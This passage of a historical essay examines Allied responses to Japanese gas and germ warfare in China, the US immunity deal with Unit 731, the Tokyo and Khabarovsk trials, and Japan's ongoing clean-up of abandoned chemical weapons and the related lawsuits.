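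The second warning was about evidence that the Axis was preparing to use gas, as though gas warfare had not yet begun. But the US Army's Military Intelligence Service wrote in a wartime handbook that Japan had used toxic gases "on a limited scale many times in China". Under the terms of the first warning, Japan had already given the United States grounds to retaliate.

### Why was the first warning hollow?

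In June 1942 the United States could not have carried out Roosevelt's threat. Grunden calls such threats "largely hollow" because the Americans had too little gas in the Pacific for a large response. Until the mid-1930s the Chemical Warfare Service had averaged about $1.5 million a year in funding and some 500 army personnel. In 1942 it received a billion dollars, but it needed time to make munitions and ship them across an ocean. American bombers also could not regularly reach Japan's main cities until they could fly from the Marianas two years later.

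The United States eventually made about 135,000 tons of chemical agents, but the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon, whom Grunden cites, judged it unprepared for gas warfare in the Pacific throughout the war. Grunden is a little less severe and thinks it could have used gas on a large scale near the end.

The other obstacle was the risk that if the Americans used gas against Japan, Germany might use it against the Allies. Germany had made about 70,000 tons. The danger was greatest for the planned landings in France, which an American army expert estimated after the war that German gas could have delayed by six months. Moon's *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* argues that the alliance controlled American gas policy and that American conduct sometimes conflicted with American declarations. China also belonged to the alliance, but protecting it evidently mattered less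 than keeping gas out of Europe.

A month after the first warning, Koo, by then China's ambassador in London, submitted a detailed written appeal about Japan's use of gas to the Pacific War Council, a meeting of the allies fighting Japan. Wakabayashi writes that Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Australia and New Zealand ignored it.

Roosevelt also found gas abhorrent and did not want a reason to use it. He kept receiving reports of gas use in China, but he and his advisers attributed the attacks to local commanders. American Heritage calls this interpretation correct, but the 1939 order to use blister agents and Hata's testimony about sneezing gas contradict it. If Roosevelt had recognised the attacks as Japanese policy, he would have had to carry out his threat or openly abandon it.

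### Did the warning help China?

Grunden reports that the Japanese used more of the harmful gases in China in 1942 and 1943, but suggests that Roosevelt's warnings may have contributed to a later decline. The dates support the reported increase better than they support an effect from the warnings.

| Date | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Japan's chemical warfare school stopped offensive training | GHQ, AFPAC |
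| 1942–43 | Japanese troops used more vomiting and blister agents in China | Grunden |
| July 1944 | Tokyo forbade Red agent at Hengyang | Hata's diary |
| Summer 1944 | The army recalled gas munitions from the front | GHQ, AFPAC |
| September 1944 | The Okunoshima plant switched to explosives | Grunden |
| 8 May 1945 | Last gas attack alleged in Chinese documents | GHQ, AFPAC |

The evidence for the increase is a list of 65 incidents that American officials compiled in October 1944. The list is a small sample of the attacks China reported, and the increase may partly reflect better reporting, since the Americans had many more officers in China after Pearl Harbor. But the list does not suggest that Japan stopped using gas after the warning.

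Judging by China's totals, the number of attacks may have fallen even as the gases became more harmful. China announced 876 attacks by November 1941 and counted 1,312 for the whole war. If both figures used the same standard, the average fell from about seventeen attacks a month to about ten. This is a rough estimate from two wartime tallies, and it cannot show whether the decline began before or after June 1942. A change in the amount of fighting could also explain the decline.

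The clearest signs of Japanese restraint in China date from the summer of 1944, two years after the first warning and one year after the second. By then American forces were capturing the Marianas, and Japanese headquarters thought the United States might use gas. The threat seems to have begun protecting Chinese soldiers only when Japan had reason to believe the Americans could carry it out. Japan ended offensive gas training in 1942, but this is weaker evidence of restraint because its troops in China kept using gas.

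Roosevelt's words may have had some effect. Tojo said they strengthened a view he already held, although he was explaining why Japan did not use gas against the Americans. GHQ, AFPAC thought that Roosevelt's "combined warning and promise" must have given Japanese leaders great comfort. Roosevelt had promised that the Americans would not start a gas war, and Washington's inaction suggested that attacks on China would not provoke one. Japan might have used even more gas in China without the warnings, but for two years they gave Chinese soldiers little visible protection.

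### Why did Allied experts dismiss the plague reports?

Roosevelt's 1942 warning mentioned only gas. It did not cover the cholera and other diseases that Ishii's men spread later in the Zhejiang campaign. The gas attacks that had prompted China's request took place in the same province.

China told its allies in 1942 that Japan had attacked four cities with plague and killed hundreds of people. According to Guillemin, biological warfare experts in Britain and the United States dismissed the complaint as not credible.

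The plague complaint was much harder to verify than a report of gas. Chemists could analyse a captured gas candle, and doctors could recognise mustard burns. But plague occurred naturally in China, and Ishii had planned the attacks to look like natural outbreaks. Guillemin thinks he largely succeeded. The targets were small cities damaged by war, and the public health doctors who reported the outbreaks had not seen the aircraft. Even Pollitzer, the League's plague specialist, had at first been unconvinced.

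By 1942, however, the evidence was better than the experts' response suggests. Chen and Pollitzer had both investigated Changde and blamed the Japanese plane. A cautious expert could still have called the case unproven, but the evidence justified sending someone to investigate.

Both governments thought germ warfare was possible. The Chemical Warfare Service was preparing for it, and in 1944 British planners considered dropping anthrax on Germany. They reported that four-pound anthrax bombs, used on a large scale, "might have a major effect on the course of the war". Britain depended on the United States for anthrax and would not have enough until well into 1945. The two governments' disbelief therefore probably had more to do with the Chinese evidence, or with what they thought Japan capable of, than with the weapon itself.

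### American proposals to use gas

Japan's gas attacks on China eventually became an argument for American gas attacks on Japan, though the aim was to save American lives. In November 1943 the United States suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days while capturing the Pacific atoll of Tarawa. The next month Major General William Porter, head of the Chemical Warfare Service, asked his superiors to let American forces use gas against the Japanese. He argued that it would shorten the war and that Japan could not retaliate because the Americans controlled the air. Grunden adds that Japan's use of gas in China provided a justification.

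The justification was reasonable. The Allied chiefs of staff had agreed to treat a gas attack on any ally as an attack on the United States or Britain, so Washington could have described its own use of gas as retaliation. Porter also had some support in the press, with the New York Daily News declaring, "We Should Gas Japan". But Major General Thomas Handy of the Army's Operations Division refused because the Germans might then use gas against the landings in France.

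Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed this objection. George Marshall, the army chief of staff, had already wanted to use gas before the invasion of Okinawa. On 29 May he urged Stimson to consider it against the last Japanese strongholds: "just drench them and sicken them". General Joseph Stilwell, who had collected evidence of Japanese gas attacks as military attaché in China, also recommended gas for the invasion of Japan. General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, saw no reason not to use it immediately.

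Public opposition was weakening too. In September 1944, 75 per cent of Americans polled disapproved of using gas to shorten the Pacific war. That share fell to 65 per cent in March 1945 and 54 per cent in June, according to the National WWII Museum.

Other senior officers doubted that gas was worth using. Admiral Ernest King, the chief of naval operations, thought high explosive was more effective, pound for pound. General Henry Arnold of the Army Air Forces had rejected a plan to spray mustard on Japan's rice fields because he thought his bombers had better targets. Since the Americans had considered such a plan, Tojo's reported fear that they might destroy Japan's rice was plausible.

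In June the Operations Division wrote a paper for Marshall in favour of using gas. The division acknowledged a serious danger that Japan would retaliate against civilians, especially in China, Manchuria and Korea, but expected this to happen "only to a limited extent". It suggested that President Truman discuss the plan with Stalin and then with the Chinese leader, Chiang Kai-shek. Roosevelt had threatened to use gas to protect the Chinese, but the army was now considering it to save American soldiers.

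Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, replied on 20 June that Roosevelt had ruled out using gas first. That objection made sense only if Japan's gas attacks on China did not count as first use, but Roosevelt had said in 1942 that he would treat such attacks as attacks on the United States. A secret army report considered whether the United States could fake an incident to justify using gas, which would have been unnecessary if officers had taken the 1942 warning literally. The report concluded that the truth would soon come out.

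Grunden writes that Marshall's superiors turned him down on moral and policy grounds, while American Heritage suggests that Marshall never took the plan to Truman. The atomic bombings in August ended the discussion.

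## Why was nobody tried in Tokyo for gas or germ warfare?

Less than a year after George Marshall proposed drenching the last Japanese strongholds with gas, American lawyers in Tokyo were preparing to prosecute Japan's leaders for using gas in China. They had good evidence but removed nearly all of it from their case within eleven days. In the germ warfare case, American intelligence officers kept the best witnesses away from the prosecutors, and in 1947 shielded them from trial in return for their data.

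The Tokyo tribunal opened on 3 May 1946 with 28 defendants. Joseph Keenan, an American, headed the International Prosecution Section, which chose the evidence. China's team was little more than its prosecutor, Hsiang Che-chun, and his assistant, Henry Chiu, and it depended on American help. *Against Invisible Enemies* (2012), a study of how the Chinese used the germ warfare issue in the early Cold War, stresses that Chiang Kai-shek also relied heavily on American aid. He was fighting a civil war and had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington over evidence.

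### Morrow's evidence on gas

Keenan sent two American lawyers, Colonel Thomas Morrow and David Nelson Sutton, to China with Chiu. Morrow was to investigate gas and Sutton germ warfare. Zhao Xu's *Faustian bargain for bio-war knowhow* (2022), a China Daily article that quotes many of the American documents, places their trip between 12 March and 12 April 1946.

Morrow found witnesses who could have testified. A deputy director of China's Army Medical Corps had personally diagnosed mustard burns around the eyes, armpits and groin in 30 or 40 soldiers at Yichang. Mustard gas burns moist skin worst, so the pattern supports his diagnosis. A gas defence officer had also seen the burned men and had taken photographs at Yichang. Brigadier General Wang Chang-ling, who ran China's gas defences, had found howitzer shells containing hydrogen cyanide on a battlefield in 1943 and had seen a dozen poisoned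 soldiers, three of whom died. He still had his notebook with the analyses. Morrow also had Japanese documents and testimony indicating that Tokyo had permitted the use of gas in emergencies up to 1942.

On 13 May Morrow and a colleague, Kenneth Parkinson, put all this into a draft brief on Japanese aggression in China and sent it to Keenan and to General MacArthur, who headed the Allied occupation. The draft listed "the outlawed use of poison gas" beside the massacre of civilians and prisoners. The indictment, which the prosecutors had lodged on 29 April, already alleged in an appendix that Japan had used poison gas in China, and cited the 1899 gas declaration.

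### How the gas evidence disappeared

While Morrow was still in China, Lieutenant Colonel Beebe of the Chemical Warfare Service had begun questioning Tojo, Hata and four other officers. Morrow learned in mid-May what they had told him. The final brief, the International Prosecution Section's *All China Military Aggression 1937-1945* (1946), bears the date 24 May. It still mentioned gas in passing, gave the Chinese casualty figures and noted that Japan had manufactured poisonous gases. But Morrow and Parkinson had cut the eyewitnesses, diaries, photographs, medical records and captured munitions. They now gave three reasons for not over-emphasising the subject:

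- Japan had used gas only in emergencies, and mostly tear, sneezing and vomiting gas rather than blister agents.
- Gas had caused a very small share of China's 3.8 million or more casualties.
- Hata and Tojo had pointed out that Americans used similar gases in labour disputes, and Tojo had asked about the atomic bomb.

The claim about emergencies and mild gases relied on the word of men who had strong reasons to lie, and the doctor's evidence from Yichang contradicted it. The percentage in the casualty argument was correct, since 26,968 injured is about 0.7 per cent of 3.8 million. But the legality of gas did not depend on the number of victims, and the same prosecutors pursued crimes against Allied prisoners that had far fewer victims.

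The atomic bomb was a worry. On 14 May, the day after Morrow's draft, the American defence lawyer Ben Bruce Blakeney raised Hiroshima in court while arguing that killing in war was not murder. Leaving out the gas evidence could not keep the bomb out of the trial, but it spared the prosecutors from having to explain why using mustard gas was a crime but burning and irradiating a city was not.

The revised brief also set aside China's complaint to the League about gas in October 1937, on the ground that the Japanese "emphatically deny" it. From then on, prosecutors were to receive any evidence about gas through Colonel Geoffrey Marshall, head of the Chemical Warfare Service's Tokyo office.

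This gave the service control over evidence about a weapon it wanted to keep. A conviction would have criminalized something that George Marshall, Stilwell and the service's own chief had all recommended during the war. This motive is an inference, but the service's influence is hard to doubt because the new passages came largely from Beebe's interviews.

Yuki Tanaka suggested a different motive to the Associated Press in 1988. He thought Washington wanted to keep Japan's knowledge of chemical and biological warfare for its own use, and said Morrow "was summoned home abruptly" early in the trial. This motive is not very convincing for gas, because the United States had made far more of it than Japan and had little to learn. Morrow's departure cannot explain the deletion either, since he co-authored the shortened brief.

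The prosecutors also had a defendant they could charge, since Hata was on trial. He had told Beebe that his troops in China used no chemical weapons except sneezing gas and tear gas. The gas allegation stayed in the indictment, but the prosecution never tried to prove it, so the judges did not have to decide whether Red agent was a poison gas.

### Why Sutton found too little on germ warfare

Sutton had a harder job than Morrow because the doctors who had reported plague in Chinese cities had not seen the aircraft, nobody had taken statements from victims at the time, and he had no mandate to investigate thoroughly in the towns. But according to Zhao, he had three willing expert witnesses. Chen Wengui and Robert Pollitzer had both investigated the outbreak at Changde. P. Z. King, a senior health official, had written the report on four plague attacks that China sent to its allies in 1942.

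A good defence lawyer could have challenged the credibility of such witnesses. Pollitzer and Rong Qirong had both at first doubted that the Japanese caused the Zhejiang outbreaks. In June, the prosecutors registered Rong's new report on the origins of plague in Zhejiang under the name W. W. Yung in the International Prosecution Section's *Analysis of Documentary Evidence* (1946).

Pacific Atrocities Education, an American advocacy group, says in *Three stages of interrogations* that Sutton's report to Keenan ran to 37 pages and covered Quzhou, Ningbo and Changde. The group dates the report 12 April, the day the China trip ended, but Zhao's date of 23 April is more plausible. Sutton wrote in his covering letter that "the evidence is not sufficient to justify the charge".

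He was probably right, given the evidence he had. But the people who could have supplied the missing evidence were in Japan, and other Americans were questioning them. In February 1946 the US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* had reported that the occupation authorities had found Ishii and questioned him. Early in March, before leaving for China, Morrow met Lieutenant Colonel Arvo Thompson, one of the army's biological warfare investigators, and asked to interview Ishii, but he did not get permission.

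Sutton was also slow to use the evidence he was given. Around 9 May, Hsiang left on Sutton's desk the translated testimony of Chimba Osamu, a soldier who had deserted from the Nanjing unit in 1944. Chimba described how Ishii's men had spread disease in Zhejiang and Jiangxi in 1942, which gave Sutton the insider account his report had lacked. Zhao notes that the Chinese prosecutors last appear in Sutton's court diary two days after Hsiang left the testimony. On 4 June, Keenan told his staff that army intelligence, under Major General Charles Willoughby, would control a new central interrogation centre.

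Germ warfare did come up briefly in court. In August 1946 Sutton read out a Chinese statement that a Japanese unit in Nanjing had injected prisoners with poisonous serums. The tribunal's president, Sir William Webb, asked whether he would offer more evidence, and Sutton said he did not expect to. When the Dutch judge, Bert Röling, learned about Unit 731 in 1981, he had forgotten the exchange or thought nothing of it. *The United States and the Japanese Mengele* (Reed, 2006) quotes his complaint that the crimes had been "kept secret from the court by the U.S. government". Röling was right about the secrecy, but mistaken if he meant that the court had heard nothing.

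### The investigators from Camp Detrick

The men questioning Ishii's staff came from Camp Detrick in Maryland, the centre of the American biological weapons programme. Their job was to find out what Japan had learned, not to decide whether the research had been criminal.

| Investigators | When | What they were told about human experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Murray Sanders | Autumn 1945 | There had been none |
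| Arvo Thompson | Early 1946 | Ishii himself denied them |
| Norbert Fell | Spring 1947 | Ishii's staff admitted them |
| Edwin Hill and Joseph Victor | Autumn 1947 | Researchers described them disease by disease |

American intelligence was interested in Japanese germ warfare before the war ended. In May 1944 MacArthur learned of a captured diagram of a Japanese germ bomb, and a report that December included a detailed map of the Nanjing unit. Sanders reached Japan two days before MacArthur. Decades later, Sanders said that in 1945 MacArthur had let him promise the Japanese scientists that they would not face trial. If so, the immunity deal began before the tribunal existed, but the claim rests on Sanders's memory.

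Ishii had faked his death, so American intelligence had to find him before Thompson could question him. Ishii's daughter recalled in 1982 that Thompson claimed to be an emissary of President Truman and "literally begged" her father for secret data. Thompson learned little, because Ishii kept denying the experiments for another year.

### The Soviet request

The Soviet Union had captured some of Ishii's officers, and in September 1946 Soviet prosecutors gave the Americans statements from Major Karasawa Tomio and three other prisoners. Karasawa described an experiment in which Ishii's men tied about twenty people to poles around a germ bomb and set it off, so that the fragments would carry plague and anthrax into their wounds.

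Frank Tavenner, an American prosecutor, turned the Soviets down on 13 December. In *Bacteriological Warfare*, a memorandum to the Soviet prosecutor A. N. Vasilyev, he explained that the tribunal would not hear evidence of atrocities unless the prosecution could connect it with at least some of the accused (Tavenner, 1946). An experienced American had spent seven weeks investigating Ishii's unit and found no evidence that the General Staff in Tokyo directed the experiments. Tavenner therefore thought it unreasonable to ask the Soviets to bring their witnesses to Tokyo.

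The rule was real, but Tavenner had weak grounds for applying it. The investigator was presumably Thompson, and Ishii had lied to him. The inquiry depended on the suspects' own word, so it was a poor reason to turn away two officers who were ready to contradict them.

There was also an obvious defendant in General Umezu Yoshijiro, who had commanded the Kwantung Army from 1939 to 1944 and was therefore Ishii's superior. Tsuneishi describes an earlier connection, a memorandum of 23 April 1936 in which Itagaki Seishiro, the Kwantung Army's chief of staff, proposed the unit to Umezu, who was then vice-minister of war. Both men were on trial in Tokyo. The memorandum shows only that they helped create the unit, and Tavenner had probably never seen it, but it suggests that prosecutors who searched the army's files properly would have found some evidence.

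The Soviets then asked to question Ishii themselves. The State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee, which handled occupation policy in Washington, filed the request as *SWNCC 351/1*. Washington agreed on condition that American specialists interviewed the Japanese first, and Fell went to Tokyo to do so. By the time Colonel Smirnov questioned Ishii on 16 June 1947, Fell had heard far more than Smirnov would. *Affidavit of Interrogation of Ishii, Shiro on 16 June 1947* (1947), the archive record, lists an American lieutenant colonel as the "sponsor" of the interview.

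### What did the Americans promise?

On 6 May 1947 MacArthur reported to Washington in a top-secret radio message that the statements of Karasawa and his superior, Kawashima Kiyoshi, had been "confirmed tacitly by Ishii". Ishii now claimed to know which germs suited each part of the Far East and how to use them in cold climates. He offered to describe the programme in detail if he, his superiors and his subordinates received written immunity. MacArthur thought the Americans could probably get more information with a lesser assurance, that what the Japanese said would stay in "intelligence channels" and would not become evidence of war crimes. He asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to decide.

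Army lawyers were meanwhile working with much less evidence. A War Department telegram of 22 June, *WAR 80671* (1947), asked the occupation's Legal Section for everything it had on Ishii's group, and stated that the evidence the section had did "not warrant such charge". In *Kawashima, Karawaza, Hata, King affidavits* (1947), written eight days later, the prosecutors summarised four statements they held. "Hata" is probably the deserter Chimba, whom American files called Hataba, rather than the general. So the lawyers had two confessions from Unit 731, an account from its sister unit in Nanjing and King's report on the plague. This was much more than Sutton had brought back from China, and Fell's interviews would have added the rest.

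A report of 1 August 1947, prepared for the coordinating committee's Far East subcommittee, supported the deal on the grounds that the value of the Japanese data was "of such importance to national security as to far outweigh" the value of a war crimes trial. It argued that the data came from the only known controlled experiments on how germ weapons affected people, and that a trial would reveal the data to every country. The report acknowledged that the Nuremberg tribunal had condemned similar experiments as war crimes. Three weeks later, an American court in Nuremberg convicted sixteen people, most of them doctors, over Nazi medical crimes and sentenced seven to death.

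In September the State Department objected to promising Ishii immunity, though it did not object to letting him go. It believed the army could get the information without a promise, and it feared that a promise might seriously embarrass the United States later. It recommended that MacArthur make no commitment but still keep the information secret and not prosecute.

Zhao writes that Washington later sent MacArthur directives containing the assurance about intelligence channels. The matter took a long time to settle. The catalogue that lists *SWNCC 351/1* also lists a later paper on the Soviet request, SANACC 351/3, and the committee took the name SANACC only in late 1947. Reed writes that the prosecutors' documents on Unit 731 went to President Truman in 1947, but nobody knows what he thought of them.

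Ishii does not seem to have received the written guarantee he asked for, but officers who needed his help gave him verbal assurances. The U.S. government had decided not to try him regardless of any promises, and he died at home in 1959.

The scientists also got money. Tsuneishi found two memoranda from July 1947 in which Willoughby listed cash payments, food, gifts, entertainment and hotel bills. The total was no more than 150,000 to 200,000 yen, or $3,000 to $4,000 at the occupation's exchange rate. Willoughby called it "a mere pittance" for the results of twenty years' research, and complained that new limits on his budget would make it harder to get the Japanese to talk.

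### Was the data worth it?

Willoughby was asking for more money when he praised the data, and he exaggerated. He described twenty years of work, but Ishii's laboratory had been operating for only thirteen. The Camp Detrick scientists were better judges, though they too had an interest in the data being important. Hill and Victor reported in December 1947 that the Japanese had established what doses of various bacteria would infect a human being. They wrote that American laboratories could not have done this because of "scruples attached to human experimentation".

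That information was real and hard to get in any other way, at least for the deadliest diseases. But the collection behind it was patchy. Of the 850 cases in Tsuneishi's table, only 403 had specimens fit for medical use. For experimental plague, Ishii's favourite weapon, only 42 of 180 cases did.

The diseases were also largely the wrong ones for the American germ weapons programme. Plague and cholera make up 381 of the 850 cases. In the 1950s the US Army chose brucellosis as its first germ weapon and later adopted tularaemia and Q fever. The Japanese list has three cases of brucellosis and none of tularaemia or Q fever. Anthrax, with 36 cases, was the most useful overlap.

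Ishii also had no proven weapon to offer after the disappointing attacks on Chinese cities and the failure in Zhejiang. *Cultural context in medical ethics* reports that scholars now doubt the value of the data he supplied and blame the American military for bungling the debriefing. The data probably saved Camp Detrick some work on a few diseases, which is much less than Willoughby and the committee thought they were getting.

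Officials in 1947 could not have known all this, but they knew they were competing with the Soviet Union. Secrecy was their better argument for the deal, though the deal could secure only partial secrecy. The Soviets already had Kawashima, Karasawa and other members of the unit in custody and could question them for as long as they liked. The Americans kept the specimens, the written reports and the men in Japan to themselves.

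BioEdge, a bioethics news site, summarises an article that puts much of the blame on American scientists, who won over the army's lawyers. This is partly fair, because Camp Detrick's investigators created the demand for the data, but MacArthur and Willoughby negotiated for it and the State Department accepted the result. *Global research on Unit 731 medical atrocities* discusses a 2006 article by the bioethicist Jing-Bao Nie, who called the cover-up complicity in the name of national interest.

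The worst thing about the bargain is that the Americans overlooked the kind of killing they prosecuted when the victims were American. In 1945, doctors at Kyushu Imperial University in Japan cut up eight captured American airmen alive. An American military court in Yokohama tried the case in 1948, convicted 23 people and sentenced five to death, none of whom was executed. Ishii's doctors had also cut up Chinese and Russian prisoners alive, over many years. The victims' nationality may not have been the only reason for the difference, since the Kyushu doctors had little to offer in exchange, but it is hard to imagine MacArthur making the same recommendation if Unit 731's known victims had been mostly American.

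### The trial at Khabarovsk

The Soviet Union held its own trial in Khabarovsk, in the Russian Far East, in the last week of December 1949. The twelve defendants ranged from General Yamada Otozo, the last commander of the Kwantung Army, to a medical orderly. They included the army's chief medical officer, as well as Kawashima and Karasawa, whose statements Tavenner had declined to use. The charges covered only germ weapons, so nobody was tried for gas there either.

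The court convicted all twelve and sentenced them to between two and 25 years in prison. It could not impose the death penalty, which the Soviet Union had abolished in 1947 and did not restore until January 1950. Tsuneishi writes that all the prisoners had gone home by 1956, except for one who killed himself just before he was due to return.

The trial was also propaganda. The Soviets had been interrogating these men for about four years, and they brought them to court two months after the Communists took power in China. *Against Invisible Enemies* describes how the trial shook Chinese observers and added momentum to the alliance China and the Soviet Union signed in February 1950. The Soviets published the proceedings that year in English as well as Russian, and the newspaper *Izvestia* demanded that the Americans arrest Ishii.

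MacArthur dismissed the trial as "false communist propaganda", according to Reed. But in May 1947 he had told Washington that Ishii tacitly confirmed what Kawashima and Karasawa had described. Most Western newspapers ignored the Soviet charges, and the trial had little influence outside the Communist countries until 1981, when the American journalist John Powell drew on it for an article on Unit 731.

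All twelve defendants admitted their guilt, as people in Soviet political trials generally did, and historians have good reason to suspect coercion. But MacArthur's message shows that Ishii accepted the main points of two of the confessions while he was under American protection and out of reach of Soviet interrogators. Hill and Victor's report also supports the testimony about the diseases that Unit 731 studied in prisoners, and the Soviets cannot have written the testimony to match the report, because it was secret. Neither document confirms the defendants' estimates of how many people died.

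Historians may soon be able to judge the confessions better, because in December 2025 China's national archives released Soviet files that Russia had supplied. China Daily reports that the files include interrogation records and internal Soviet correspondence from 1939 to 1950, which could show how the statements changed over four years of questioning. Global Times' *New evidence of the Japanese troops' biological and chemical warfare crimes* (2026) reports that Gong Wenjing, who directs research on Unit 731 at the Harbin Academy of Social Sciences, said in November 2026 that comparing Russian, American, Japanese and Chinese records had strengthened the evidence of germ warfare. It gives no examples of statements that the comparison confirmed or disproved.

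## What happened to the victims, the weapons and the ban after 1945?

The Tokyo tribunal convicted nobody of using gas. The Japanese army had left large quantities of it in China's soil and rivers, where it has injured people ever since. By the end of March 2026, Japan had recovered 183,241 munitions and destroyed 149,378 of them, and had missed four deadlines for finishing the work. Chinese victims who sued in Tokyo convinced the judges of the main facts but did not win lasting compensation.

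### How did the army hide its gas?

On 12 August 1945, three days after the Soviet Union attacked Manchuria, men of Unit 516, a Kwantung Army chemical warfare unit, threw drums of chemical agent off a railway bridge into the Nen River. Another unit buried more than 200 drums in two pits. Deng and Evans, who describe both episodes, write that Tokyo feared the Soviets would find the stocks and conclude that Japan had violated the Geneva Protocol. The Protocol did not bind Japan, but the army had denied using mustard, so the discovery of mustard stocks would still have embarrassed it.

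Xinhua's *New evidence reaffirms Japan's germ warfare crimes in China* (2026) reports that Tanizaki Hitoshi, the former medic at Hailar, also said in his interview that a chemical unit based at Fulaerji, a district of Qiqihar, secretly buried large numbers of gas shells during the retreat. Tanizaki served several hundred kilometres away and may only have heard about the burials. But the location is plausible, because the worst accident with abandoned gas that Deng and Evans record happened at Fulaerji.

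In November Jin Shicheng, the museum researcher who studied the Hailar forms, presented records of a Unit 516 clean-up detachment, about 70 men who moved, buried and dumped chemical weapons before the main Japanese forces withdrew. Historians already knew that Unit 516 had dumped gas, so the main new information is who did it. Global Times reports that Jin hopes records of the men will lead to burial sites, but it names no site found this way so far.

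### How many weapons did Japan leave?

The governments' early estimates differed widely. The first two figures below come from Deng and Evans, and the rest come from Japan's Cabinet Office, which runs the clean-up. The largest known deposit is at Haerbaling, in Jilin province.

| Estimate or count | Area | Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1992 | All China | 2,000,000 |
| Japan, 1996 | Jilin province | 700,000 |
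| Declared under the 1993 treaty | Haerbaling | 300,000–400,000 |
| Japan's current estimate | Haerbaling | Between 100,000 and 200,000 |
| Recovered by March 2026 | Haerbaling | 100,163 |
| Recovered by March 2026 | All China | 183,241 |

Some of the gap between China's figure of two million and the number recovered is easy to explain. Chinese authorities had destroyed or partly treated 300,000 munitions before Japan began its own work, and a local committee reported in 1953 that 45,000 lay under the Tumen River, beyond recovery. Adding both figures to Japan's count gives only about 530,000. If China's figure is right, nearly 1.5 million munitions must still be in the ground or under water.

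That is possible, since China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts more than 120 places where people have found such weapons. But China estimated that 1.8 million of its total of two million were in Jilin, and Haerbaling, the province's main deposit, seems to hold far fewer than the two governments once thought. The early totals were therefore probably much too high. Japan's estimate for Haerbaling can be properly checked when the digging there ends.

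### Who has the gas injured?

China estimated in the 1990s that abandoned gas had killed or injured 2,000 people since the war. Deng and Evans could link about 500 injuries and five or six deaths to specific accidents. Accidents have continued since then, yet Global Times' *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* (2026) still gives an official figure of "more than 2,000", which is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

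Many victims did not know what they had found. In February 1970, five farmers in Heilongjiang province tried to defuse a shell so they could make a farm tool from it. They had often done this with ordinary shells, but this one contained mustard and lewisite. At Fulaerji in October 1987, workers tried to identify the liquid in a barrel by setting fire to it. The liquid was mustard, and it injured over 200 people.

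The best-known accident happened in Qiqihar on 4 August 2003, when construction workers dug up five barrels of mustard gas and sold them for scrap. Sixth Tone's *Ghosts From the Shells* reports that 44 people went to hospital and that Li Guizhen, a scrap collector, died within days. The survivors faced failing businesses, neighbours who shunned them, and expensive medical problems, including damaged lungs and eyesight. Japan paid China 300 million yen after the accident but did not call the money compensation.

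The gas is dangerous even to trained people in protective suits. On 26 May 2026 a corroded shell leaked at Haerbaling and injured a worker. According to the minutes of a Cabinet Office panel that met in June, officials think that a trace too small for the detectors to pick up touched the worker's skin as the suit came off, and that the worker then did not wash thoroughly enough.

### Will Japan finish by 2027?

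The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, requires a state to destroy any chemical weapons it abandoned on another state's territory and to pay for the work. Japan had previously said that it lacked evidence the munitions found in China were its own, and that it had sent only agents such as tear gas there. Joint surveys in the 1990s led it to accept that most of the munitions were Japanese and that some held mustard and lewisite. By March 2026 it had spent about 587 billion yen on the work, according to Cabinet Office figures.

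Japan originally had until 2007 under the Chemical Weapons Convention to destroy the chemical weapons it had abandoned in China. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) extended the deadline to 2012 and later approved plans running to 2016, 2022 and now 2027. Chinese diplomats count four missed deadlines and warn of a fifth. They also complain that Japan cut this year's clean-up budget by 22 per cent, as Xinhua's *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) reports. The cut followed a year of record spending and weapons destruction.

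Japan plans to finish digging up munitions at Haerbaling by the end of September 2027 and to destroy the last of them two months later. It dug up 27,369 in the year to March 2026, in a season that ended in January. At that pace, it would recover about 44,000 more by September 2027, for a total of about 144,000. If the pits hold more than that, Japan will have to work faster or miss the deadline.

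The clean-up would continue elsewhere even after success at Haerbaling. OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022* (2022) sets the 2027 deadline for Haerbaling and for weapons already in storage and declared by the end of 2022, but requires only "best efforts" at several other sites. Japan was supposed to draw up a plan for three of these, Jiamusi, Shangzhi and Hunchun, by the end of 2023, but the two governments did not agree on one until May 2026. Work at two large tanks of chemical agent in Liaoyuan is also behind schedule. Japanese officials told the June panel that they could not yet see a clear end date.

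The Delegation of China to the OPCW (2026) blames the delays on Japan's attitude to history and lack of commitment. Japan must bear part of the blame, since it left the weapons in China and has had almost thirty years to clear them. But the work also depends on Chinese cooperation. For example, Japan could not obtain land for a destruction site at Xinzhou and had to move the site to Taiyuan. A former head of the Japanese clean-up office told the panel that China probably had information about burial sites but seldom shared it, while Chinese diplomats want Japan to supply accurate locations.

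### What did the Japanese courts decide?

In August 2002 the Tokyo District Court, ruling on a claim by 180 Chinese plaintiffs, became the first court in Japan to find that the army had waged germ warfare in China. According to Time, Judge Iwata Koji said the attacks were part of Japan's war plans and "carried out under orders from the central army". This was close to the connection with Tokyo that the American prosecutor Frank Tavenner had found missing in 1946.

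The court still refused compensation, holding that international law gave individuals no right to sue a state for war damage, as The Japan Times' *Ruling recognizes Unit 731 used germ warfare in China* (2002) reports. Japan Press' *Court says Japanese Army waged germ warfare but rejects Chinese claim* adds that the court also held that treaties between Japan and China had settled the question and that the pre-war state was not liable for such illegal acts. The Tokyo High Court upheld both the findings and the refusal in 2005.

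People injured by abandoned gas had a better argument, because they could blame the post-war government for leaving it there. In September 2003 the District Court accepted this argument and awarded the 13 plaintiffs 190 million yen. Japan Press' *Court orders government to pay for damages from poison gas weapons* reports that the judge criticised the government for failing to investigate the weapons and tell China about them, even after the two countries restored relations in 1972.

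The High Court reversed the award in July 2007. According to The Japan Times' *Chinese hurt by abandoned arms lose redress on appeal* (2007), it reasoned that the accidents would have happened even if Japan had told China where the weapons were and how to dispose of them. Several victims were hurt because they did not recognise what they had found, so this reasoning is hard to accept for every accident. The judges may have been uneasy too, since they attached a two-page postscript calling for a political settlement, a step that China Daily's *Tokyo court throws out weapon case* (2007) describes as rare.

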